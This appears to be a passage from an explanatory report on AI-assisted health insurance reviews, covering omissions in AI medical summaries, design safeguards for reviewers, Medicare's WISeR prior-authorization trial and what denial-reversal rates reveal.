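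The order and wording of the facts can also affect the decision. The summary mentions Joan's wish to lose weight before her high blood sugar, which may suggest that she wants semaglutide mainly for weight loss. "The plan has no record of a metformin claim" makes it sound as if she never took the drug. "The plan's records begin last year, when she joined" would be equally true, but would give the reviewer a reason to call her doctor.

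Language models do change emphasis in this way. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) tested four models' summaries of news interviews and product reviews. In about 22% of cases, the summary's tone differed from the original's, usually because a positive or negative text became neutral, or a neutral text became positive or negative. At most 4% of any model's summaries reversed the tone completely. About 6% of summaries relied heavily on the beginning of the text. The models are now old. The researchers also measured only the text, so the results don't show whether readers would have decided differently.

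### How often summaries leave something out

Omissions are common in AI-written summaries of medical records. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, summarize 25 hospital stays. Their software picked out ten facts per stay that the summary might have missed, and two clinicians judged each one independently. Both clinicians confirmed at least one clinically meaningful omission in 24 of the 25 summaries. The summaries averaged 2.8 omissions confirmed by both clinicians, and 5.6 confirmed by at least one.

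Most of the missing facts would have no bearing on a particular coverage decision, so this doesn't mean that 24 of 25 summaries would mislead an insurer. The clinicians also disagreed about 70 of the 250 facts. They saw short AI-written explanations that may have influenced them, and the test included no decoys to show how readily they would call any fact an omission. But they judged only ten facts per stay and may have missed other omissions.

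Physicians who use such tools complain far more about omissions than about invented statements. In Kahl, Frieden and colleagues' *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (2026), ten physicians commented on 147 summaries. Reviewers classified 46 comments as concerning missing information and 5 as concerning invented or wrong information. The tool used a version of GPT-4 from March 2023 and could handle only a few thousand words at a time, so newer tools should do better with long files. But some of the missing facts, such as a patient's evaluation for a kidney transplant, were in notes the tool had processed. In another case, the tool confused moderate with severe narrowing of a heart valve, a difference that could decide whether a plan pays for surgery.

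Published error rates are hard to compare. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a proposed checklist for such studies, cites rates of invented content from 1.47% to 61.6%. The low figure is the share of sentences that contained invented content in a study by Asgari and colleagues. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, they examined 12,999 sentences and found that 44% of the invented content could affect a patient's diagnosis or care. If each sentence independently has a 1.47% chance of containing invented content, a 20-sentence summary has a 26% chance of containing some (1 − 0.9853²⁰).

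Counting whole summaries gives much higher figures. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, checked summaries of 100 emergency visits. Lin and colleagues report that 47% of the GPT-4 summaries in that study left something out and 42% contained invented content.

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited AI scribes, which draft a medical note from a recorded consultation. They found errors in between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes, depending on what counted as an error. Omissions made up 23% of the errors, compared with 54% to 86% in other audits, so they may not be the main problem in every kind of AI-written document.

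None of these studies measured how often a summary leaves out a fact that would change the coverage decision, which is what an insurer most needs to know.

Reviewers can't be relied on to notice these gaps. Omissions are harder to catch than invented statements because there is nothing in the summary to check against the record. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians caught only a quarter to a third of planted omissions. In another study, clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions, which the paper calls an optimistic upper bound. The paper's own AI checkers found 25% to 37% in their best configurations, so adding a second model may not solve the problem.

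Summaries also repeat errors already in the record. In a small pilot for *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026), researchers planted diagnoses that the patients' records didn't support. Of 14 such diagnoses, 7 appeared in the AI summaries, and the one clinician who reviewed them thought 5 of those 7 would probably lead to unnecessary tests or changes in treatment. An insurer's summary could similarly present one doctor's passing suspicion as an established diagnosis, which might help or hurt the patient's request.

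### Do summaries change reviewers' decisions?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether AI-written summaries distort insurance reviewers' reviews or their explanations of denials. Mello and her co-authors found no studies comparing reviews with and without AI on denials or on denials later reversed on appeal, according to Becker's report *‘Risks of supercharged flaws’ persist in AI-driven prior authorization, Stanford researchers say*. Experiments in other settings show that people anchor on AI advice, but most tested the effect of a suggested answer, and a summary may have a different effect.

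The closest medical experiment found no statistically significant loss of accuracy. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025), eight physicians answered 19 questions about each of eight patients with heart failure. For some patients the physicians had only the medical record, and for others they also had an AI summary with references to the original notes. They answered 88.1% of questions correctly with the record alone and 86.7% with the summary. They were slightly faster with the summary, but that difference was not statistically significant either.

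The study was small, with about 30 completed questionnaires in each group, so the true effect on accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of five percentage points to a gain of three. The researchers also designed the summaries around a list of important facts about heart failure, so the summaries were unusually likely to contain the answers. An insurer could design summaries around its coverage criteria in the same way, but a general summary of the file might not contain the facts a reviewer needs.

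When the physicians had a summary, they answered 69.5% of the questions without opening the record. That share was only 28% when the question was whether the patient had a reason to avoid ACE inhibitors, a common class of heart drugs. That question closely resembles whether Joan can take metformin. It's encouraging that physicians usually opened the record for it, but they had no quota of cases to finish.

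The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes the closest parallel to an insurer's work, a tool that summarized asylum interviews for the British officials who decide the claims. Interview transcripts can exceed 50 pages, and the summaries cut the time officials spent reviewing them by an average of 23 minutes, or 32%. A spot check found decisions of similar quality with and without the tool.

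However, specialists had checked every summary beforehand and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, so the pilot couldn't test how officials would respond to a misleading one. The officials interviewed thought the summaries had not influenced their decisions, but this is weak evidence because people are often unaware of anchoring.

### Should reviewers judge hard cases without a summary?

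Mello and her colleagues at Stanford think AI-written summaries can distort the review. In their February 2026 policy brief, they argue that AI may have assembled the information a reviewer relies on, and that if the summary gives her a preconceived idea of the right answer, she isn't an independent check on the software. They are responding to insurers, who often answer criticism of AI by pointing out that a medical professional makes every final denial. According to Stanford Health Policy, they also argue that reviewers may lack the time, expertise and incentives to question what the AI produces.

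Mello and colleagues therefore want insurers to attest that they use AI only to approve straightforward requests. A medical professional would assess more complex requests without an AI-curated summary or a recommended denial. Mello and colleagues accept that this would save less time. Becker's reports that their January article in *Health Affairs* also points out that insurers haven't disclosed how long people spend on files that end in denial. That figure would help show whether reviewers use the summaries alongside the record or in place of it.

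The best argument against this proposal is that few reviewers read a long file in full. Kahl and colleagues cite a study in which outpatient notes at one medical center grew 60% longer over a decade. Clinic doctors spend close to 80 minutes a day reading charts before appointments, according to an estimate in *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries*. An insurance reviewer with 15 minutes and a 300-page file has to skim. If a linked summary directs her to page 212, she may see more of the relevant evidence than she would have found alone.

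Without AI summaries, reviewers still wouldn't necessarily see the whole record. Stanford Health Policy notes that insurers lack direct access to medical records and rely on summaries, often written by non-clinical staff in doctors' offices. Doctors' own summaries have gaps too. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated primary care records, clinicians rated the AI better than human authors at not leaving out important information, but they rated the AI summary higher overall in only 25 of 70 cases. In one AI summary, the reason given for raising a patient's dose of a diabetes drug was that her condition was getting worse, when the doctor had raised it because she had tolerated a lower dose of metformin.

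The length of the file may determine which side is right. Let k be the chance that a reviewer finds the decisive fact by reading the record in the time she has, s the chance that the summary contains it, and m the chance that she reads the record anyway after seeing the summary. With a summary, her chance of seeing the fact is

s + (1 − s) × m × k

Suppose, for illustration, that she reads one page a minute for 15 minutes and the fact is equally likely to be on any page. Suppose also that the summary includes the fact 85% of the time, and that she still reads the record in 20% of cases.

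| Length of file | Chance of seeing the fact, record alone | Chance with a summary |
|---|---|---|
| 15 pages | 100% | 88% |
| 60 pages | 25% | 86% |
| 300 pages | 5% | 85% |

On these assumptions, the summary makes the review of a short file worse and the review of a long one much better. But real reviewers don't pick pages at random. A search for "metformin" would find page 47 of Joan's file in seconds, so an insurer should compare a summary with both a good search tool and unaided reading. The summary's advantage also shrinks if longer files lead to more omissions, or if the insurer gives reviewers less time because they have summaries.

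Mello and colleagues are right to object to the recommended denial, because it adds no evidence and can easily bias the reviewer. Their case against all summaries is weaker when the file is long. A narrower rule would let reviewers use a summary to find evidence but require them to check the original record for any criterion they consider unmet before they deny care.

### Comparing four designs

Insurers could change what the reviewer sees in several ways, and most of these changes can be combined.

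| Design | Effect in Joan's 60-page case | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Record first, summary afterward | The reviewer may find page 47 before the summary influences her | She may run out of time before page 47 |
| Each statement linked to its source page | She can quickly check every statement | No link leads to page 47, because the summary doesn't mention metformin use |
| Evidence for and against each criterion | The software has to look for signs that Joan tried metformin | If the search fails, its silence looks like evidence against her |
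| Recommendation withheld | She forms her own view of the request | The sentence about metformin claims still points to a denial |

The most common safeguard is to link each statement to its source. Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) studied AI drafts of hospital summaries at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*. Senior physicians flagged more inaccuracies in drafts that began with AI than in those that did not, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. The hospital then linked every fact in its AI summaries to the original note. Physicians in Verma and colleagues' experiment valued such references, and some of the British asylum officials said the lack of references limited the time they saved.

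In a Stanford pilot, an AI tool for writing hospital discharge summaries combined citations with repeated cross-checks against the patient's notes. TechTarget reports that 11 hospital physicians used the tool for 10 weeks. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes errors as rare and the time saved as modest. These physicians were treating the patients and could notice a missing fact from memory, which an insurance reviewer can't do.

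Links help readers catch invented statements but not omissions, because a missing fact has no link to click. To find omissions, Lin and colleagues trained software on 3,500 hospital stays to predict which sentences in the notes a doctor would include in a summary. For a new stay, the software picks the 100 highest-ranked sentences, and a language model checks whether the AI summary covers each one. The reviewer then sees a list of what may be missing. A check takes less than 20 seconds and costs between $0.03 and $0.13.

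An insurer couldn't adopt this software unchanged, because a sentence that matters little in a hospital summary may decide a coverage request. The insurer could instead start from the plan's criteria and list every page that mentions metformin, its brand names or a reason to avoid it. This list would work more like an index than a summary. A legal opinion on the asylum tools, reported by the British immigration law website EIN, draws the same distinction and objects that the tools create new text for officials to consider instead of organizing the existing evidence.

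The software also needs a way to report when it can't determine whether a criterion is met, and current models often fail to identify such cases. *Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models* tested six models on 222 cases under South Korea's coverage rules for cancer drugs. The models correctly identified 86.5% to 98.6% of the cases that clearly qualified or clearly didn't, but only 44.6% to 70.3% of those that lacked the information needed to decide. Such a model could easily treat Joan's missing metformin record as a failed criterion.

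For a proposed denial, the best format is probably an index organized by criterion, with links to the pages of the record and no recommendation. Any criterion without evidence should appear as unresolved, so that someone asks the doctor before the insurer denies the request. Reading the full record first makes sense for short files.

Insurers could test these designs with their own reviewers, using files from denials they later reversed. Half of the reviewers would see the record with a summary, and half would see only the record. If reviewers found the decisive fact 80% of the time without the summary and 60% with it, a test with about 80 reviews in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That number of reviews is small for an insurer that handles thousands of requests a week.

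### What an explanation of a denial must preserve

Summaries written after a denial are instead meant to help someone understand the decision and act on it. An insurer might send the patient a plain-language version of its letter, or a clinic might use software to sort the denials it receives. Patients can also paste the letter into a chatbot.

A faithful summary of a denial letter needs six details. The table shows how a short, friendly summary of an invented denial letter for Joan's semaglutide could lose each one.

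| Detail | Joan's letter | Careless summary | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the insurer denied | Semaglutide injection, 12 months | "Your diabetes medicine" | She thinks the plan has stopped covering glipizide |
| Exact criterion | A trial of metformin, or a medical reason to avoid it | "You must try metformin first" | She takes a drug that made her ill |
| Missing evidence | Records showing that she took metformin | "We need more information" | Her doctor sends the wrong records |
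| Deadline | 180 days after she receives the letter | "You have time to appeal" | She misses the deadline |
| Route of appeal | Written appeal by mail, fax or website | "Contact us if you disagree" | She phones, and nobody records an appeal |
| Type of denial | Clinical: not medically necessary | "There was a problem with your paperwork" | She resends the form instead of appealing |

The type of denial affects what Joan should do next and which legal protections apply. If the insurer rejected an incomplete form, her doctor may only need to send the missing page. If it decided that semaglutide wasn't medically necessary, she may need to appeal and can ask whether a qualified professional reviewed the case.

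Clinics and pharmacies need some details that patients don't. Joan's pharmacist needs to know that resubmitting the claim won't work until the insurer changes its decision. The clinic needs the insurer's reference number and the exact record to send.

The explanation also has to match the real reason for the decision. Suppose the reviewer denied semaglutide because she found no evidence of metformin use. If the insurer then asks a language model to explain the denial, the model might write that guidelines recommend trying other treatments first. That sounds reasonable but omits the one fact Joan could correct. Insurers should therefore have the model work from the reviewer's recorded reason, which also makes it easier to meet the legal duty to give a specific reason.

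Stanford Health Policy suggests that AI could make insurers' benefit letters easier to understand, and research on hospital documents supports this. Xi (2026) reports that in *Large language models (LLMs) substantially improved patient comprehension of discharge summaries*, Kumar and colleagues used language models to translate discharge notes into plain language. Patients, especially those who had more difficulty with health information, understood the new versions better. But the study tested discharge notes rather than denial letters, and a clear explanation of a denial can still omit the patient's deadline to appeal.

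The weak point of AI-written text may be administrative details. In *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters*, Awan and Raza (2026) tested three language models on writing requests to insurers for approval. The letters had accurate diagnoses and thorough accounts of earlier treatments, but lacked billing codes and didn't specify how long the approval should last. An explanation of a denial could likewise explain the medical reason clearly but give no usable instructions for an appeal.

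### When a person should check the explanation

Having a person check every explanation would be expensive and may not work well. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes a study in which most physicians missed significant errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. Suppose 1% of explanations contain a wrong deadline or appeal address, one patient in ten would otherwise appeal successfully, and losing that appeal costs the patient $6,000. The expected loss is 0.01 × 0.1 × $6,000 = $6 per explanation. Under the escalation rule, a $4 check is worthwhile if it catches every error, but if it catches only half, it saves $3, which is less than it costs.

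For these details, a fixed template is better than a language model or a human check. The software can copy the drug's name, the deadline, the appeal address and the type of denial directly from the insurer's records, so that the language model writes only the explanation around them. The original letter should always accompany the summary so the patient or her doctor can compare the two.

A person should still check the model's explanation of a denial when the denial is clinical, when the letter gives several reasons, or when the decision would interrupt treatment the patient already receives. An error here could cost far more than $6,000, and a template can't prevent it. The reviewer who made the decision is the best person to check, because she knows whether she denied semaglutide for lack of a metformin record or for some other reason.

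## What is Medicare's trial of AI-assisted prior authorization showing?

Patients in Medicare's trial get less of a service once their doctors need approval for it. The results so far don't show whether the care they no longer get was unnecessary, or whether clinicians properly check the software's work before refusing a request. The trial is still unusually informative because a lawsuit has led the government to release contracts, complaints and payment rules, which private insurers rarely publish.

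### How the trial works

The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model started on January 1, 2026, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and is due to run through 2031. It applies to traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly and which had rarely required prior authorization. CMS chose one technology company per state to review requests.

WISeR covers 13 kinds of service that CMS considers vulnerable to waste or fraud. They include steroid injections for back pain, neck fusion surgery, implanted nerve stimulators, and skin substitutes (materials for treating wounds that heal poorly). Emergency care is exempt. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026) estimates that traditional Medicare spent $12.3 billion on WISeR services nationwide in 2024, or 5.3% of its spending under Part B, which mainly covers outpatient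 care. About 207,500 people in the six states used at least one of these services.

Skin substitutes accounted for 83% of that spending, largely because their average price rose from $2,300 to $21,200 per treatment in five years. Prior authorization doesn't lower prices, and CMS expects a separate nationwide payment change to cut spending on these products by nearly 90% in 2026. KFF therefore expects WISeR to have only a modest effect in its first year. The other services cost about $2 billion nationwide, and perhaps $400 million of that is in the six states if spending there matches their share of patients.

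CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) describes two options for a clinic in Washington that wants to give a Medicare patient a steroid injection. The clinic can request approval first, and the contractor should normally answer within three days, or two if the case is urgent. Or it can give the injection and bill Medicare, which then holds the payment while the contractor asks for the patient's records. The clinic has 45 days to supply them, and it may not be paid for the injection it has already given.

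If the contractor refuses a request made in advance, the clinic can resubmit it as often as it likes and ask to speak to a reviewer with relevant expertise. But it can appeal only after it has provided the service and Medicare has refused to pay, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out.

CMS has published little about what the contractors' software does. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* describes the aim as "auto-approvals" wherever possible. Cohere Health, the Texas contractor, says its technology is "never used to deny care," according to *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* in the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered.

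A licensed clinician must review every refusal on medical grounds, but CMS describes this duty in two ways. Its FAQ says that a clinician, not a machine, makes any recommendation to refuse. In the guide, the contractor first determines that a request fails the criteria, and a clinician then reviews it to "confirm" this. The guide's wording would allow software to suggest the refusal first, which could bias the clinician toward refusing. Contractors can also dismiss a request without considering medical necessity, for instance because a billing number is missing.

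### How contractors earn money

A contractor earns nothing for approving a request. It earns a payment for a refusal only if no resubmission within 120 days is approved and no later appeal succeeds. CMS calculates the payment in four steps. The example below uses $17,200, KFF's national average for a nerve stimulator procedure, and a hypothetical past denial rate of 5%.

| Step | What CMS does | Result |
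|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Takes the average Medicare payment for the whole visit in that state | $17,200 |
| Discount | Subtracts the share of such claims that Medicare already denied as medically unnecessary in 2025 | $16,340 |
| Payment rate | Multiplies by 25% | $4,085 |
| Quality adjustment | Multiplies by 100%, 95% or 90%, depending on the contractor's score | $4,085, $3,881 or $3,677 |

When the contractor reviews a bill after treatment, CMS bases the contractor's payment on the amount Medicare would have paid on that claim. CMS settles accounts at least 120 days after each quarter ends, but it may advance half of the expected payment earlier. If an appeal later succeeds, CMS takes the money back from the contractor.

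### Do the safeguards offset the incentive to refuse?

CMS argues that its payment rules give contractors a reason to decide correctly the first time. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a contractor bears the cost of every resubmission but can earn only one payment per patient for a given service. CMS also audits decisions, and it can demand a corrective plan, withhold payment or remove a contractor.

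The cost of resubmissions is a much better deterrent for cheap services than for expensive ones. Suppose a clinician's review costs $37.50 (15 minutes at $150 an hour), approving a request costs almost nothing, and each wrong refusal either lasts or ends after one more review. Let P be the payment for a lasting refusal, C the cost of a review and s the share of wrong refusals that last. A wrong refusal is profitable on average if

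s × P > C + (1 − s) × C

For an injection with a hypothetical benchmark of $400, P is $95, and wrong refusals are profitable only if more than 57% of them last. For the $17,200 stimulator, they are profitable if more than about 2% last. The cost of extra reviews is therefore too small to matter for expensive procedures. This calculation leaves out the threat of removal, and it doesn't show that any contractor refuses requests to make money.

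The quality adjustment is also weak. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that sued CMS for records about the trial, points out that a poor score cuts payments by only 5% to 10%. A contractor whose score fell from best to worst could make up the loss with 11% more paid refusals.

Appeals don't fully solve the problem, because the contractor keeps the payment if the patient gives up after the first refusal. DLA Piper notes that earlier Medicare audits by firms paid on contingency led to denials and a large backlog of appeals.

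CMS has also introduced an exemption for clinics with at least 10 requests and a 90% approval rate. Contractors may lower the approval threshold but not raise it. The exemption could spare these clinics a lot of paperwork. However, the contractor decides which requests count as approved, and it could lose payments with each clinic it exempts. Virtix Health, the Washington contractor, nevertheless set its threshold at 80%, according to its *WISeR Model* page.

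The critics are probably right that the payment formula favors refusal, at least for costly procedures, so CMS's best safeguards are its audits and its power to remove a contractor. Lawmakers were still asking in June 2026 when CMS would release the audits and what would lead it to remove a contractor, according to Healthcare Dive.

### CMS's records from the first months

By March 2026, CMS had written to four of the six contractors about their performance. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, a Newsweek report by Hanson, describes the letters, which EFF obtained through its lawsuit.

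| Contractor | CMS's complaint | Reply in the released records |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took responsibility and said it had resolved most causes |
| Zyter, Arizona | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients | Blamed technical problems and said they didn't affect clinical review |
| Virtix, Washington | Blank or incomplete letters, and "denial patterns that raise questions" | None |
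| Innovaccer, Ohio | Online portal not working by an extended deadline | None |

CMS also required a corrective plan from Virtix for missing the 72-hour deadline. Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026) stresses that this finding concerned speed, not the accuracy of the company's AI. Other records that EFF obtained mention a request that went unanswered for 83 days. The records show that CMS noticed and acted on problems, but also that it launched the trial before some contractors were ready.

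About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software was incomplete and that it would approve every request automatically until the missing parts worked. Early approvals in Ohio may therefore provide little information about its AI. The plan also did not guarantee quick answers, and one medical provider reported waiting more than six weeks for the tracking number that goes on the bill.

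The figures on refusals are incomplete. According to EFF, two contractors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix refused more than it approved. Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* cites Washington Post figures showing that about 62% of requests in Texas were approved initially, and 84% after a physician's review. By comparison, PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* gives an approval rate of more than 92% for Medicare Advantage in 2024. A lower rate in the trial isn't surprising, since CMS chose WISeR services because it suspected overuse. Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS office running the trial, also expected some variation from Medicare Advantage at the start.

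The Texas figures could mean two different things. If Cohere's own physicians reviewed the requests that the software hadn't approved, they approved 22 of every 38, or about 58%, which would be good evidence that they didn't simply accept the software's result. But if the 84% includes requests that doctors resubmitted with more documents, more than half of the initial refusals were later reversed. Published accounts differ on this point, and they don't show whether the final decisions were right.

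As of December 2026, CMS doesn't appear to have published complete figures on resubmissions, reversals or appeals. In a June letter, lawmakers complained that CMS had released no comprehensive data and asked for many of these figures (Office of Representative Suzan DelBene, 2026).

### What hospitals told Congress

The most detailed figures on delays to care come from hospitals in Washington state, not from CMS, and Cantwell's *Snapshot Report* published them in April 2026. The University of Washington's medical system reported waiting an average of 15 to 20 days for an answer to a prior authorization request, and nearly 100 of its patients were waiting for steroid injections. In the state hospital association's survey of 16 hospitals, procedures that used to take about two weeks took four to eight weeks.

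One patient, 78-year-old Michael Edgerly, requested an injection for severe back pain and was refused on March 4. The injection was approved on March 30, more than seven weeks after his first request. He canceled an anniversary cruise while he waited, and could walk again after the injection.

These figures fit CMS's finding that Virtix missed its deadlines, but they describe one state and one contractor during a difficult launch. Cantwell, a Democratic senator from Washington, opposes the trial, and hospitals lose income when they can't perform procedures. The comparison for the university system is also doubtful. The report gives earlier approval times of one day for urgent requests and three for standard ones, but traditional Medicare rarely required approval. Those times match what the report describes as CMS's deadlines, so they may not be measured times.

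Neither CMS's records nor the hospitals' figures show how good the clinicians' reviews were. They don't include how long a clinician spent on a file, whether she saw the software's conclusion first, or how often she disagreed with it.

### How much less care patients received

A study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett in the medical journal *JAMA* provides the best evidence on the trial's effect. They compared the six states with the rest of the country, before the launch and during the trial's first six months. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to other states, and other WISeR services by 19.5%.

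The approval requirement probably caused most of the decline. Procedures that CMS had planned to include but left out showed no significant change, according to Money Talks News' *Medicare Made Doctors Ask an AI Gatekeeper First*. The drop in injections shrank from about 21% in the first quarter to about 9% in the next, which suggests that delays and confusion caused some of the initial drop. The drop in other services shrank only from 21% to 18%.

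Neprash says the study can't show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. A fall in treatment could come from correct or incorrect refusals, patients who gave up, or doctors who stopped asking. The study also can't isolate the effect of AI, because it compares states that required approval with states that mostly didn't. Human reviewers working without AI might have produced the same decline. To measure the software's effect, CMS could randomly assign requests to reviewers with and without it, then check a sample with blind second reviews.

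### Repeal attempts and the lawsuit

In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, concluded that WISeR is a rule, so CMS should have submitted it to Congress before it took effect. The office found that the launch notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies, Hanson reports. The finding didn't stop the trial, but it allowed opponents to seek a vote on repeal. On July 16, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up the repeal resolution.

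Opponents have also tried to remove the trial's funding. National Law Review's *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?* (2026) reports that the House Appropriations Committee voted in June to bar CMS from spending federal money on it. The bill stalled, and Congress instead passed a temporary spending law that left WISeR running. That law was due to expire on December 11, 2026, so the next spending bill could still end the trial.

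EFF requested records about the software in January and sued for their release in March, in federal court in California (*Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violation of the Freedom of Information Act*, 2026). By November, it had received about 1,800 pages, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*. The pages include the contractors' agreements and applications, the rules for scoring quality, and weekly status reports. EFF had also asked for any tests of the software for accuracy, bias or invented content, but it lists none among the records it has received. CMS may not have released them yet, or they may not exist.

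The records also include a June 2025 planning document that discusses adding cancer treatment, air ambulances and medications without publicly available coverage criteria. Sutton said in June 2026 that CMS wasn't considering any changes to the list. If CMS did add those medications, patients and doctors would have no public criteria to check a refusal against.

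## How are wrong coverage denials found and corrected?

Wrong coverage denials are mostly found when a patient or doctor challenges them, and few people do. A successful challenge usually corrects one denial and leaves in place the rule, model or habit that caused it. Finding other wrong denials takes a deliberate search, such as re-examining a random sample of denials that nobody appealed.

### From resubmission to lawsuit

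A patient denied coverage has up to four ways to get the decision changed without going to court. Regulators and judges can also correct denials, but they take much longer.

| Route | Who must act | Usual time | What it repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resubmission | The doctor's office | Days | One request |
| Discussion between physicians | The patient's doctor | Days | One request |
| Internal appeal | The patient or doctor | Up to 30 days before treatment, or 72 hours if urgent | One denial |
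| Independent review | The patient in most private plans; automatic in Medicare Advantage | Up to 30 or 45 days, or 72 hours if urgent | One denial |
| Regulator's audit | The regulator | Months or years | Many denials, if the regulator demands it |
| Lawsuit | Patients and their lawyers | Years | One denial, or a whole class |

Suppose Joan Pruitt's insurer has denied her semaglutide because it has no record that she took metformin. If her doctor's office gets the old clinic's note, it can send the request again with the note attached. Resubmitting is often the quickest way to supply a missing document. Large insurers took a median of about one day to answer a standard request in 2025, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). But the appeal deadline normally keeps running in the meantime, and a denial corrected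 this way isn't counted in the overturn rate, because nobody appealed it.

A patient's doctor can ask to discuss a denial with one of the insurer's physicians, in what insurers call a peer-to-peer discussion. The discussion helps most when the reviewer misread the file or when the two physicians disagree about what the patient needs. Insurers often allow only a short time to arrange the call, and the doctor may not be free when the insurer's physician is.

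A patient who is denied coverage has 180 days to file an internal appeal and can add new evidence. A reviewer who took no part in the first decision then reconsiders the claim for the insurer. If the insurer still refuses, the patient can ask for an independent review by physicians outside the company, whose decision binds the insurer.

Access to independent review depends on the type of insurance. A Medicare Advantage plan that upholds its own denial must automatically send the case to an independent reviewer. Medicaid plans don't have to do this, and most states don't offer an outside medical review, according to KFF's *New OIG Report Examines Prior Authorization Denials in Medicaid MCOs*. Medicaid patients can request a state hearing, but they did so for only 2% of the denials that plans had upheld.

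Audits can review denials that nobody challenged. CMS audits some Medicare Advantage insurers each year, according to *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), a report by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG). An insurer that breaks the rules must carry out a corrective plan, and CMS closes the audit only after the insurer shows that it has largely fixed the problem. CMS can also impose fines. Oversight of Medicaid plans is weaker. Healthcare Innovation's *Audit Highlights Medicaid MCOs’ High Rates of Prior Authorization Denials* (2023) reports that most state Medicaid agencies didn't routinely check a sample of denials. In *High Rates of Prior Authorization Denials by Some Plans*, the inspector general recommends that CMS require states to do these checks.

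Lawsuits are the slowest way to correct wrong denials. Patients sued Cigna over its PxDx denials in 2023, and the trial is scheduled for November 2027. A class action can compensate thousands of people, but too late to change their treatment.

### What a 95% reversal rate means

In June 2026, the HHS inspector general (OIG) published *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, which covers requests made to 19 Medicare Advantage insurers in June 2024 for admission to a skilled nursing facility, where patients recover after a hospital stay. These insurers had 29.3 million members, about 86% of Medicare Advantage enrollees, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026).

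The insurers denied 12% of the requests. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of those denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the denials that they appealed. For 10,000 requests, this works out as follows:

- 10,000 × 12% = 1,200 denials
- 1,200 × 18% = 216 appeals
- 216 × 95% = about 205 reversals
- 1,200 − 216 = 984 denials that no appeal ever tested

So the insurers reversed about 17% of all their denials (205 of 1,200). The share that were wrong could be far higher, because it depends mostly on the 984 untested cases. If every reversal corrected a wrong denial, and the 11 denials that insurers upheld were right, the total would vary like this:

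| Share of untested denials that were wrong | Wrong denials in total | Share of all 1,200 denials |
|---|---|---|
| None | 205 | 17% |
| 25% | 451 | 38% |
| 50% | 697 | 58% |
| 95% | 1,140 | 95% |

The last row is unlikely because hospitals and families probably appeal the cases they expect to win, so a larger share of the unappealed denials should be correct. But some people don't appeal because they are ill, confused by the letter or able to accept a different kind of care, and the denials they receive may still be wrong.

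Even the 17% can include denials that weren't the reviewer's mistake. If the hospital left out the therapist's notes and sent them only with the appeal, the first reviewer may have judged the file correctly. The patient still needed the care, as Joan did, but the remedy depends on why the reviewer didn't consider the notes. The insurer should ask for missing notes before it denies a request, whereas a reviewer who overlooked notes in the file needs more time or better tools.

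Insurers may also reverse denials for strategic reasons. In KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), KFF points out that an insurer expecting few appeals might prefer to concede them. If it upheld a denial and the independent reviewer disagreed, the plan's star rating would suffer. (Star ratings are Medicare's public quality scores, which also affect the bonuses that plans receive.)

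That incentive will soon weaken. According to PQA's *Medicare Program; Contract Year 2027 and Certain Contract Year 2026 Policy* (2026), CMS will drop both measures of how plans handle appeals from the 2029 star ratings, though it will still publish the results separately. A lower overturn rate after that could mean that first decisions had improved, or just that insurers had less reason to concede appeals.

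HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, published the same month, gives figures for two more intensive kinds of care. The table combines them with KFF's denial and appeal rates. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Type of facility | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials reversed | All denials reversed |
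|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |

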